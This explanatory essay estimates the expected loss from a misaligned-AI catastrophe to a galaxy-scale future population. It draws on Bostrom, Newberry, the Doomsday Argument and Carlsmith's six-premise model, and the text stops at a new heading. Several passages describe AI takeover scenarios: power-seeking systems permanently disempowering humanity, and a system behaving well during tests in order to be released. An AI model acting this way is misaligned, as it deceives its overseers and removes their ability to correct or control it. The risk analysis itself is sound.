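# Estimating the Scale of Catastrophic AI Risk to a Galaxy-Scale Population

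## What has to be estimated

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future potential. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is one technology that might cause such an event, and philosophers and forecasters have tried to estimate the danger. Some of their estimates count only the roughly eight billion people alive now, while others count a galaxy-scale population, meaning the people or other minds that live, or could live, around a large share of the Milky Way's stars. The totals therefore differ by dozens of orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

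The AI in question is misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Training can produce one by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted the training but was not the intended one. The worry is that a far more capable system might have the same kind of fault and end up outside anyone's control.

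Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish misalignment from misuse, where a person deliberately does harm with AI, and from systemic risk, where harm emerges from the way many systems and institutions interact. A probability of "AI catastrophe" that covers all three will be at least as high as one for misaligned AI alone, so it matters which one a forecaster has given.

"Existential" is harder to define. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, start with the simplest definition, extinction, and show that it is inadequate. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and rules for thousands of years, with no possibility of revolt, until a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but the takeover did the worst of the damage. A definition based on humanity's lost potential handles that case, but it works less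 well if the regime's subjects have a slight chance of escape, because then nobody can say whether the loss is permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore prefer to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the average value of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes "a large fraction" more exact by comparing the loss with the difference in value between the future humanity can now expect and the future if humanity died out at once and painlessly. An event that eliminated 90% of that difference would qualify, and Greaves thinks 50% would also be a reasonable threshold.

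These definitions usually agree, but the arithmetic has to use the same event throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and may even prosper but never regain influence over where civilisation goes. A forecaster might reasonably give disempowerment a 10% probability and extinction a much lower one. Multiplying that 10% by the lives lost in an extinction would then overstate the expected loss from extinction.

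### Three meanings of a risk to the galaxy

Catastrophic risk to a galaxy-scale population usually means the loss of future people. Humanity dies out, or loses control of its future, before it has settled other stars, and the people who would have lived there never exist. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the loss by the value that would otherwise have existed. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the biggest difference was between the two wars, because only the second would end human history, though he believed most people would see it between peace and the first war.

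A galactic civilisation might also form and then perish, which Bostrom calls "subsequent ruination". In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that this is close to inevitable without very strong government across the galaxy, because independent settlements would keep risking an event that destroys all of them. Two candidates are vacuum decay, in which a very high-energy experiment tips space into a more stable state that spreads at the speed of light, and self-replicating spacecraft controlled by a hostile superintelligence. In a follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), Stone quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a civilisation with 100 billion settled systems goes through 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. If each system independently had one chance in 100 billion per century of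 starting such an event, the chance that at least one did would be about 63% per century.

That argument relies heavily on speculative physics. Stone puts the probability that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day", and grants that civilisations might never set one off if they came to share the same values. Vacuum decay could also happen without misaligned AI, so an estimate of all galaxy-ending risks does not measure AI risk alone.

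The population at risk may also include alien civilisations. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a misaligned superintelligence from Earth would spread through the universe as fast as it could, perhaps by sending radio signals that trick other civilisations into building a copy of it. If life is common and superintelligence rare, humanity is therefore risking every living world within reach. One commenter replied that other civilisations presumably went through their own AI transition thousands to millions of years ago, so an AI from Earth might not be much of a threat to them.

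The size of this risk depends first on whether anyone else lives in the galaxy. The standard tool is the Drake formula, which gives the average number of technological civilisations in the galaxy at any one time. According to *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), the formula can yield almost any number, depending on the assumptions, and it leaves out how far away the civilisations are. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) uses such a wide range of inputs that the low end of its result falls below 10<sup>−100</sup>. Humanity is alone in the galaxy in 32% of the possibilities it considers, down from 48% in the analysis it revises. If humanity is alone, the loss to other civilisations is zero. Greaves deliberately excludes unrelated alien civilisations from the value of humanity's future, so any harm to them needs a separate calculation.

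### The expected loss and its factors

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and EU law has nearly the same wording, in the part of the AI Act that the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. The usual way to combine the two is to multiply them. Let E be the catastrophe and L the loss it causes. Then

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]

Here P(E) is the probability of the catastrophe. Square brackets mark an expected value, so E[L] is the expected loss and E[L | E] is the average loss in cases where the catastrophe happens. The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever one believes about AI. The full version has another term for the loss when the catastrophe does not happen, but that term is zero because L counts only what the catastrophe causes.

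P(E) means little unless its period is stated. The period risk is the risk within one century, and the cumulative risk is the risk over the whole future. A small period risk can add up to a large cumulative one. At 1% per century, the risk over 100 centuries is about 63%.

The severity, E[L | E], is where most of the trouble lies. A simple way to break it up is

E[L | E] = N × (T ÷ *l*) × D × Q

- N is the number of people alive at any one time in the future that the catastrophe prevents.
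- T is how long that population would have lasted, and *l* is the length of a life, so that N × (T ÷ *l*) is a number of lives.
- D is the difference in value per life between the future without the catastrophe and the future with it.
- Q is the chance that this difference persists, so that no later event would have wiped it out anyway.

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) uses a closely related calculation to value any feature of the world. It multiplies the feature's average value per unit of time by how long the feature lasts and by how far it depends on the event in question. One version includes a separate factor for the probability that the feature is present at all.

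T usually comes from a hazard rate, the probability per year or per century that a civilisation ends, given that it has lasted until then. If the hazard rate is constant, the expected duration is one divided by that rate. A rate of 1% per century gives about 10,000 years, and 0.01% per century gives about a million years.

D is easy to overlook because many calculations set it to the whole value of a good life without saying so. That is right if the catastrophe leaves the galaxy empty. But a misaligned AI might fill the galaxy with minds of its own, and D is smaller if their lives go well. Greaves points out that replacing humanity with another kind of intelligent and sentient being, artificial or not, need not be a catastrophe at all from an impartial point of view. If the AI's future instead contains great suffering, D is larger than the value of a good life, because the suffering adds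 to the loss of that life.

Some round numbers show how the parts fit together. Suppose ten billion people live at any one time, each for 100 years, and humanity would otherwise last another million years. That makes 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup>, or 10<sup>14</sup> lives. Let the catastrophe leave nothing of value behind, so that D is one good life, and let there be an even chance that the difference persists. The loss, if the catastrophe happens, is 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> lives. With a 1% probability of catastrophe, the expected loss is 5 × 10<sup>11</sup>, or 500 billion lives. The people alive at the time contribute only 100 million of that, one part in 5,000, and nobody in this example has left the Earth. (The inputs are not outlandish. Our World in Data's *The future is vast* (2022) combines 11 billion people, 88-year lives and 800,000 years to get 100 trillion future births, which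 is also 10<sup>14</sup>.)

If a billion star systems each had the same population, N would be a billion times larger, and the expected loss would rise by the same factor, to 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> lives.

The factors affect the estimate very unequally. Raising the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 10% raises the estimate tenfold. Raising the number of lives from 10<sup>16</sup>, Bostrom's figure for an Earth that stays habitable for a billion years, to 10<sup>36</sup> raises it by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>. Two forecasters who put the probability at 1% and 10% would disagree sharply about policy this decade, but their disagreement would make little difference to a galaxy-scale estimate.

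That holds only for upward revisions, though. A probability cannot exceed one, so raising P(E) from 1% can increase the answer by at most two orders of magnitude, but lowering P(E) can shrink the answer by any factor. Q can also be arbitrarily small. If the difference had only one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of persisting, that would cancel all of the gain from the larger population.

### Averages that mislead

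An expected loss is a mean, and a mean can be very far from any likely outcome. In the example above, there is a 99% chance that nothing is lost, so the median loss is zero, while the mean is 500 billion lives. The mean and median can also differ widely when people average estimates. If five guesses at the number of future lives are 10<sup>10</sup>, 10<sup>12</sup>, 10<sup>16</sup>, 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>50</sup>, the median is 10<sup>16</sup> and the mean is 2 × 10<sup>49</sup>. Replacing the four smaller guesses with zero would leave the mean practically unchanged.

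MacAskill and colleagues also warn that the expectation of a product is not usually the product of the expectations, so multiplying the average population by the average duration may not give the average number of person-years. Imagine two equally likely futures. In one, 10<sup>20</sup> people spread across the galaxy and last 10,000 years. In the other, 10<sup>10</sup> people stay at home and last 100 million years. The average population is about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> and the average duration about 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> years, which multiply to 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> person-years. The true average is about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is 5,000 times smaller. If Ord is right that each new settlement is another place where a galaxy-ending accident could start, large populations might well go with short durations, and multiplying the separate averages would then overstate the loss.

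### The ethical assumption

Turning a count of lives into a measure of loss requires ethical assumptions. Bostrom assumes that a life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when a life is lived or whether the person already exists. A good life around a distant star in a million years then counts as much as an equally good life in Lagos today, and the values add up without limit. Most of the very large figures depend on these assumptions. Bostrom adopts them as a simplification and does not try to settle whether they are true.

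On person-affecting views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, so people who never come to exist may count for little or nothing. An empty galaxy may not be a loss at all on views that very strongly prioritize reducing suffering over increasing happiness.

Researchers disagree about whether all this can produce a usable figure. Some think physics and demography allow a count of the lives at stake, and some think forecasters can estimate the probability of catastrophe. Critics reply that such probabilities are too unreliable to use in the calculation, and that assessors should instead measure what AI systems can do and how well the safeguards hold. Others accept the method but think the usual inputs greatly overstate what is at stake. Much of the disagreement is about how long a galactic civilisation would last, what the world would lose if a misaligned AI replaced humanity,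 how to average estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude, and whether a tiny probability of a vast loss should guide choices at all.

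## The view that the lives at stake can be counted

Astronomers know how much power the Sun gives off and roughly how many stars the Milky Way has, so they can estimate the galaxy's total starlight. Dividing that by the power needed to sustain one person, or one conscious computer program, gives the population the galaxy could support at any one time. People who defend this kind of count don't claim it is very precise, but they think it could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still be far larger than anything else at stake.

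### Bostrom's figures

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made the best-known early count. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds 10<sup>13</sup> stars. He estimated from published designs that a computer built around one star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, and that a human brain performs 10<sup>17</sup> or fewer. Each star could then run 10<sup>25</sup> human minds at once, and the supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>. For readers who doubt that minds can run on computers, he gave a second count of 10<sup>10</sup> biological people around each star, or 10<sup>23</sup> in all.

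Those are populations at a single moment, and Bostrom turned them into rates of loss. If a life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10<sup>38</sup> digital lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> per second. For biological lives, the loss is more than 10<sup>13</sup> per second. The total number of future lives also depends on how long the population lasts. Over a billion years, or 10<sup>7</sup> centuries, the supercluster would hold 10<sup>45</sup> digital lives or 10<sup>30</sup> biological ones.

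Bostrom calculated the loss from delay and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

His later figures are totals. The figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives on Earth alone is based on a billion people being alive at any time for a billion years, each living a century. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he extended this to the reachable universe. He supposed that spacecraft could reach up to about 10<sup>20</sup> stars and that a tenth of those have a habitable planet. If each planet holds the same 10<sup>16</sup> lives, the total is 10<sup>35</sup>. For digital minds he imagined Dyson spheres, which are swarms of solar collectors that capture nearly all of a star's light. These could power about 10<sup>85</sup> computational operations over the lifetimes of all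 those stars. Simulating a human life of 100 years would take about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, so the total is about 10<sup>58</sup> lives.

All three totals describe what could exist if a civilisation used its resources in this way, and none includes a probability that it will.

### From Earth to the galaxy

*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) estimates an expected number instead. It considers four scenarios, in which humanity stays on Earth, fills the Solar System, fills the Milky Way, or fills every galaxy it can reach. For each scenario, Newberry multiplies the duration in centuries by the carrying capacity, which is the number of people that the available resources can support. Since a life lasts roughly a century, the carrying capacity is also the number of lives per century.

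Newberry estimates how long humanity might last on Earth mostly from past survival and extinction rates. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, which would be surprising if natural disasters had a high chance of killing everyone. Work that Newberry cites uses this record to put the natural extinction risk at probably below 1 in 87,000 per year. Typical mammal species last between one and ten million years, and mass extinctions happen every 30 to 100 million years. Newberry uses a million years, or 10<sup>4</sup> centuries. The United Nations expected the population to reach about 11 billion by 2100, and most published estimates of what the Earth can sustain are above 4 billion. Eleven billion lives per century for 10<sup>4</sup> centuries again comes to about 10<sup>14</sup>.

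None of that evidence covers dangers humanity creates for itself. Newberry accepts that many experts put the chance of extinction this century close to 20%, but replies that these dangers can at worst reduce a future of a million years to zero, while good safeguards could extend it to hundreds of millions. A 20% chance of early extinction cuts the expected length of the future by a fifth, and a modest chance of a much longer future more than outweighs that loss. This argument works only if the danger eventually passes, because a 20% risk in every century would leave an expected future of about 500 years.

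In the Solar System scenario, energy limits the population. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so Newberry multiplies the Earth's 11 billion people by two billion and gets about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>. They would live mostly in artificial habitats in space, because planets don't have nearly enough room. Newberry treats every duration between a million years and the five billion that the Sun has left as equally likely, which averages 2.5 billion years. This gives 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> lives, or 10<sup>27</sup> to the nearest order of magnitude.

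The Milky Way has at least 10<sup>11</sup> stars, so its capacity should be 10<sup>11</sup> times larger. Its civilisation could last until stars stop forming, about ten trillion years from now. Newberry halves the average duration of five trillion years to 2.5 trillion to allow for vacuum decay, the only natural danger in the calculation that could end a whole galaxy's civilisation. Whether a settled galaxy would last that long is a separate dispute. Settling other galaxies adds capacity but not time, because star formation ends there too.

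Newberry then runs the same scenarios with digital minds, meaning conscious or otherwise morally relevant minds that run on computers. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If 1% of the Sun's output powered digital minds that used 20 watts each, the Solar System could hold about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> of them, 10,000 times the biological figure. The ratio is this large because the biological estimate allows far more sunlight per person. Dividing the sunlight that reaches Earth by 11 billion people gives each about 16 million watts, nearly all of which heats oceans and deserts. The digital estimate allows 2,000 watts of the Sun's output per mind, of which the mind uses 20.

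### Why a small credence is enough

Settling the Solar System would allow about five trillion times as many lives as staying on Earth. It therefore adds more to the expected number of lives than the Earth scenario does, unless one assigns it a probability below about one in five trillion. Newberry can therefore claim that the expected number of future lives is vast without claiming that anyone will probably leave Earth.

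Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use Newberry's scenarios to argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. They note that a 50% chance of no future people would only halve the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years gives an expected number 100 times larger than 10 billion per century for a million years. They suggest that readers who find space settlement absurd imagine looking into the future and seeing a civilisation spread across many solar systems. If that would be less surprising than winning the lottery, the reader's credence in space settlement can't be as low as one in a trillion.

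They take 10<sup>24</sup> future beings as their main estimate and think any reasonable estimate must be at least that high. But they worry about relying entirely on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they also use two lower estimates. The first, 10<sup>18</sup>, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, and the second, 10<sup>14</sup>, assumes no space settlement.

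The lottery comparison supports a weaker claim than the arithmetic requires. In the scenario that contributes most of the total, people fill the Solar System to capacity and stay for billions of years. Newberry's evidence is that robotic spacecraft have visited much of the Solar System, that governments and companies have seriously considered settling Mars, and that no known physics forbids the rest. This makes some settlement quite believable, but it is much weaker evidence that 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> people will live around the Sun. Greaves and MacAskill themselves mention that richer societies have fewer children and that the population might shrink indefinitely after 2100, and the philosopher David Thorstad objects that populations may never come near their carrying capacity. Still, such doubts don't obviously lower the credence in this scenario below the very low threshold of one in five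 trillion.

### Checking the arithmetic

Newberry's published numbers do not always follow from the method. The table below gives recomputed values, using durations of a million years for Earth, 2.5 billion for the Solar System and 2.5 trillion for everything larger. The calculations also assume 10<sup>11</sup> stars per galaxy, 10<sup>10</sup> galaxies (half of those within reach) and 20 watts per digital mind.

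| Scenario | Lives per century | Lives, recomputed | Lives, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, biological | 1.1 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Earth, digital | 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Solar System, biological | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Solar System, digital | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
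| Milky Way, biological | 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>40</sup> | 10<sup>36</sup> |
| Milky Way, digital | 2 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> |
| Reachable galaxies, biological | 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> |
| Reachable galaxies, digital | 2 × 10<sup>44</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>54</sup> | 10<sup>54</sup> |

The main discrepancy is in the biological figure for the Milky Way. Newberry says to multiply the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars, which gives 2 × 10<sup>30</sup>, but reports 10<sup>25</sup>. The error carries over to the figure for the reachable galaxies. It also shows up in the ratio of digital minds to biological people, which should not change as more stars are added but rises from about 10<sup>4</sup> on Earth and in the Solar System to 10<sup>9</sup> in the Milky Way.

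Another error is in the opposite direction. Newberry's example of an extremely conservative reader gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. The expected number of lives should then be 10<sup>−4</sup> × 10<sup>27</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup>, and the reader's tiny allowance for digital minds adds only 0.1%. Newberry's answer is 10<sup>28</sup>, which can't be right because it is ten times the figure for a Solar System that humanity is certain to settle.

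There are smaller problems too:

- The Solar System lasts 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> centuries in the text, but 10<sup>8</sup> in the table for biological people and 10<sup>7</sup> for digital ones.
- The Milky Way lasts 2.5 trillion years in the text and ten trillion in the table.
- The reachable galaxies supposedly last as long as the Milky Way, but the text has 50 trillion years and the table one trillion.
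- The number of reachable galaxies is 20 billion in one place and 8 billion in another.
- For digital minds on Earth, the text has 1,730 terawatts of sunlight and 20 watts per mind, which would support about 870 billion minds. The printed answer of 140 trillion comes from a footnote that uses 170,000 terawatts and 12 watts.

These corrections apply to the printed text and tables. Newberry also built a simulation in the online tool Guesstimate, and its inputs may differ.

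These errors don't overturn Newberry's conclusion. The Milky Way figure was too low, and a sceptic would still be left with 10<sup>23</sup> lives, which is an enormous number. But readers have very little reason to look for errors when the conclusion holds even if a figure is wrong by a factor of 100,000 in either direction. Greaves and MacAskill reprinted the 10<sup>25</sup> and calculated with the 10<sup>36</sup> that follows from it. In the same paper, they put the cost of saving a life from malaria at around $4,000. Somebody would have noticed if an error of the same size had reduced that to four cents.

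Newberry's headline figure of about 10<sup>30</sup> expected lives is harder to check, because the paper doesn't give the credences behind it. A one-in-a-million chance of filling the Milky Way with biological people would be enough to produce that figure using the table as printed, or a one-in-50-billion chance using the corrected table.

### What astronomers have measured

The power figures are reliable. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts for the sunlight that the Earth intercepts, 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> for the Sun and 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> for the Milky Way. The galaxy's output is therefore 10<sup>11</sup> times the Sun's. The galaxy may have as many as 400 billion stars, most of them dimmer than the Sun, but Newberry's method depends on total power, so 10<sup>11</sup> is a reasonable multiplier.

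The expansion of space limits how far humanity could spread beyond the galaxy. Because the expansion is speeding up, distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for anything sent from here to reach them. Ord calls the region that humanity could still influence the affectable universe. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars. That is less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can observe. About three more galaxies become unreachable every year, or one part in five billion. At that rate, it would take 50 million years to lose 1%, so Ord's numbers support Bostrom's view that safety matters more than speed.

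Other astronomers get similar answers. Redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light, and it increases with distance. Ord and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) both put the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8. An older paper, *A Map of the Universe*, gives 1.69 and estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> stars. These estimates assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, which Ord describes as well supported but unsettled. The Milky Way figures don't depend on that assumption, because gravity holds the galaxy together.

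The number of galaxies a civilisation could reach depends heavily on the speed of its spacecraft. Under Ord's rule, a craft that keeps up a tenth of light speed can go a tenth as far as light, so it can reach only a thousandth of the volume. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, studied how a civilisation might send probes to other galaxies. A summary on the forum LessWrong, *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*, gives their totals as 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%. Ord's rule would allow 2.5 billion at half light speed, about 20 times more. Part of the gap may be that the expansion of space slows down a craft that coasts, which Ord says can cut its reach by as much as half and so the volume it can reach by as much as a factor of eight. Even with a twentyfold disagreement, which would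 be serious in most sciences, the number of reachable galaxies is one of the better-known inputs to the estimate of lives at stake.

Armstrong and Sandberg also conclude that a civilisation spread across many stars could start settling other galaxies with modest amounts of energy and resources, and that humanity could probably do it in the foreseeable future if it wanted to. But if spreading between galaxies is so easy, any civilisations in millions of other galaxies would have had time to reach this one, and nobody has seen any sign of them. Perhaps there are no such civilisations, in which case the galaxies are free to settle. Or perhaps civilisations usually die out or lose interest first, which would be a reason to think humanity is less likely to settle anything. Bostrom adds that the larger the region, the more likely somebody else will have taken part of it before humans arrive.

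### What they have to guess

No telescope can show how many people will live around a star. The counts above imply very different answers:

| Source | Biological people per star | Digital minds per star |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Newberry | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

The biological estimates differ by 11 orders of magnitude, mainly because Bostrom's 2014 figure is based on people living only on planets, around one star in ten, while Newberry's is based on habitats around every star that use all of its light. The gap is even wider for a single galaxy. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of at least 250 million rocky planets in the Milky Way at the right distance from their stars for life. If each held Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives, the total would be 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>.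 Newberry's method gives 5 × 10<sup>40</sup> for the same galaxy.

So their claim that any reasonable estimate is at least 10<sup>24</sup> depends heavily on habitats or digital minds. Someone who ruled both out and gave planet-by-planet settlement of the Milky Way a 1% chance would expect about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> lives. Greaves and MacAskill would presumably answer that ruling both out is overconfident, since neither conflicts with known science.

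The digital estimates differ by less than the biological ones, but they rest on very different assumptions about how much energy a mind needs. Newberry allows 20 watts per mind, the same as a brain, and assumes that only 1% of the power reaches the minds. Bostrom's 2014 figures imply a few thousandths of a watt per mind. He assumes that computers operate close to the physical limits of efficiency and that 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second are enough to run a human mind. Nobody has built computers nearly that efficient or run a human mind on any computer.

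Astronomy can't settle whether such a program would be conscious. Greaves and MacAskill point to leading theories in the philosophy of mind according to which consciousness doesn't need biology. Newberry relies on surveys in which AI researchers expected machines to match human workers within decades, but grants that an AI that can do people's jobs might not be a person. Progress in AI since 2021 makes those forecasts look, if anything, cautious, but it does little to show that an AI with such abilities would be conscious.

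### The Doomsday Argument

The Doomsday Argument, devised by the physicist Brandon Carter, would undo the whole calculation without disputing any of the physics. It starts from the fact that people alive today are among the first 100 billion or so humans ever born. That position is extremely early if humanity goes on to have 10<sup>40</sup> members, but ordinary if it dies out fairly soon.

PBS's *The Doomsday Argument* explains the reasoning with two boxes, one holding balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other balls numbered 1 to 1,000. Somebody draws a ball from one of them without knowing which, and it is number 5. The chance of drawing it was 1 in 10 from the small box and 1 in 1,000 from the large one, so the small box is now 100 times more likely. PBS then replaces the large box with a galactic civilisation of 10<sup>20</sup> people. (The transcript also calls this "a hundred trillion trillion",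 which would be 10<sup>26</sup>.)

The Doomsday Argument drastically lowers the expected number of lives. Suppose someone initially assigns 99% credence to 10<sup>14</sup> lives on Earth and 1% to 5 × 10<sup>40</sup> lives across the Milky Way. Before any adjustment, the galaxy scenario contributes 5 × 10<sup>38</sup> lives to the expected total. The argument divides the weight of each scenario by its number of people, which lowers the credence in the galaxy scenario to about 2 × 10<sup>−29</sup>. That scenario then contributes about 10<sup>12</sup> lives, 1% of what the Earth scenario contributes. Larger scenarios no longer count for more, because the number of people in a scenario cancels out when its credence is multiplied by its size.

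Newberry first replies that philosophers disagree about whether the Doomsday Argument works, and that one well-known principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, blocks it. Under this principle, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all possible observers. More people means more chances to be one of them, so simply existing is evidence for a large population. This exactly cancels the Doomsday Argument and restores the original credences. But the principle also has an implication that many people find as hard to believe as imminent doom. Bostrom imagines physicists who have two theories of the universe left, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who accepts the principle can tell them not to bother with the deciding experiment, because the more crowded universe is already a trillion times more likely.

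Newberry also argues that the Doomsday Argument, properly understood, predicts an infinite expected population. If one's place in the order of all human births is equally likely to be anywhere, there is a one-in-*k* chance that the final total will be more than *k* times the number born so far. That distribution has an infinite mean, but only because it allows populations of unlimited size, and Newberry's own scenarios all have limits. If the total can't exceed 5 × 10<sup>40</sup>, the mean falls to about 70 times the number of people born so far, or seven trillion. That is less than a tenth of Newberry's estimate for a humanity that never leaves the Earth.

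Finally, Newberry says that the argument can only supply a starting point, which other evidence should then revise. The argument usually runs in the opposite order, beginning with credences based on all the ordinary evidence and then updating them on one's place in the order of births. Even on Newberry's reading, the other evidence in the example above would have to favour the galaxy over Earth by a factor of about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to bring the galaxy's probability back to 1%. The output of the Sun and the flight of a few probes are far weaker evidence than that.

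The lack of agreement may help Newberry more than any of the three replies. Someone who is 90% sure that the Doomsday Argument is sound still gives it a 10% chance of being wrong, and a tenth of 5 × 10<sup>38</sup> lives is 5 × 10<sup>37</sup>. To get the expected total down to Earth's 10<sup>14</sup>, they would have to give this disputed argument less than one chance in a trillion trillion of being wrong.

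## The view that the probability of catastrophe can be estimated

The expected loss depends on how many lives the future could hold and how likely a misaligned AI is to prevent them. Nobody can calculate that likelihood from past frequencies, because such a catastrophe has never happened, and critics suspect that people invent their figures. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) suggests, with some sarcasm, that anyone who finds the question too complicated can "just make up a number". Harford quotes a tweet in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone.

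Defenders of such estimates reply that anyone who makes decisions about AI already relies on one, even if it is unstated. Suppose a government could remove the risk of extinction completely by delaying a new system, but thinks the delay would be as bad as losing eight million lives, or 0.1% of the world's population. If the government counts only people alive today and still refuses the delay, it is acting as if the probability of extinction were below 0.1%. If it also counts future generations, the implied probability is far smaller.

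A stated number is also easier to challenge. Two people who both call the risk "significant" might have 1% and 30% in mind and never find out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) gives this as his main reason for using numbers in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, though he asks readers to treat them as very tentative.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the early research on AI risk, and first made the report public in April 2021. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans succeed. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware".

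He splits the catastrophe into six premises, all with a deadline of 2070, and estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
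| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fourth premises raise the question of why anyone would use a system that might turn on them. Carlsmith answers that it would be very useful. He imagines scientists engineering chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food. The scientists would keep them locked up at first, but once a pandemic started, they would face enormous pressure to let the chimpanzees help. A company testing an AI system would face the same temptation to use it, and a system that aimed to be released would have a strong incentive to behave well during the tests.

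Carlsmith gives the fifth premise a probability of only 40% because people tend to react to disasters. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of ending human control. He notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and he expects smaller AI failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. These responses might fail if AI improves too quickly for anyone to learn from the failures, or if cautious developers lose out to reckless ones.

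Modest changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on their product. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Someone could make either change without feeling they had changed their mind much. The same change has more effect on a premise with a low probability. Adding ten points to the third premise raises the product to 6.4%, while adding ten to the second raises it only to 5.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the results ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

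In May 2022 he added a note that put the overall probability above 10%, without giving new values for the premises. Treating the first two premises as certain would almost reach 10%, since the other four multiply to 9.9%. Progress in AI since 2021 makes 65% by 2070 look low for the first premise. But the premises depend on one another. If APS systems arrive decades before 2070, people will have had less time to learn how to make them safe, so the probability of the third premise should probably go up too.

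### Too many steps, or the wrong ones

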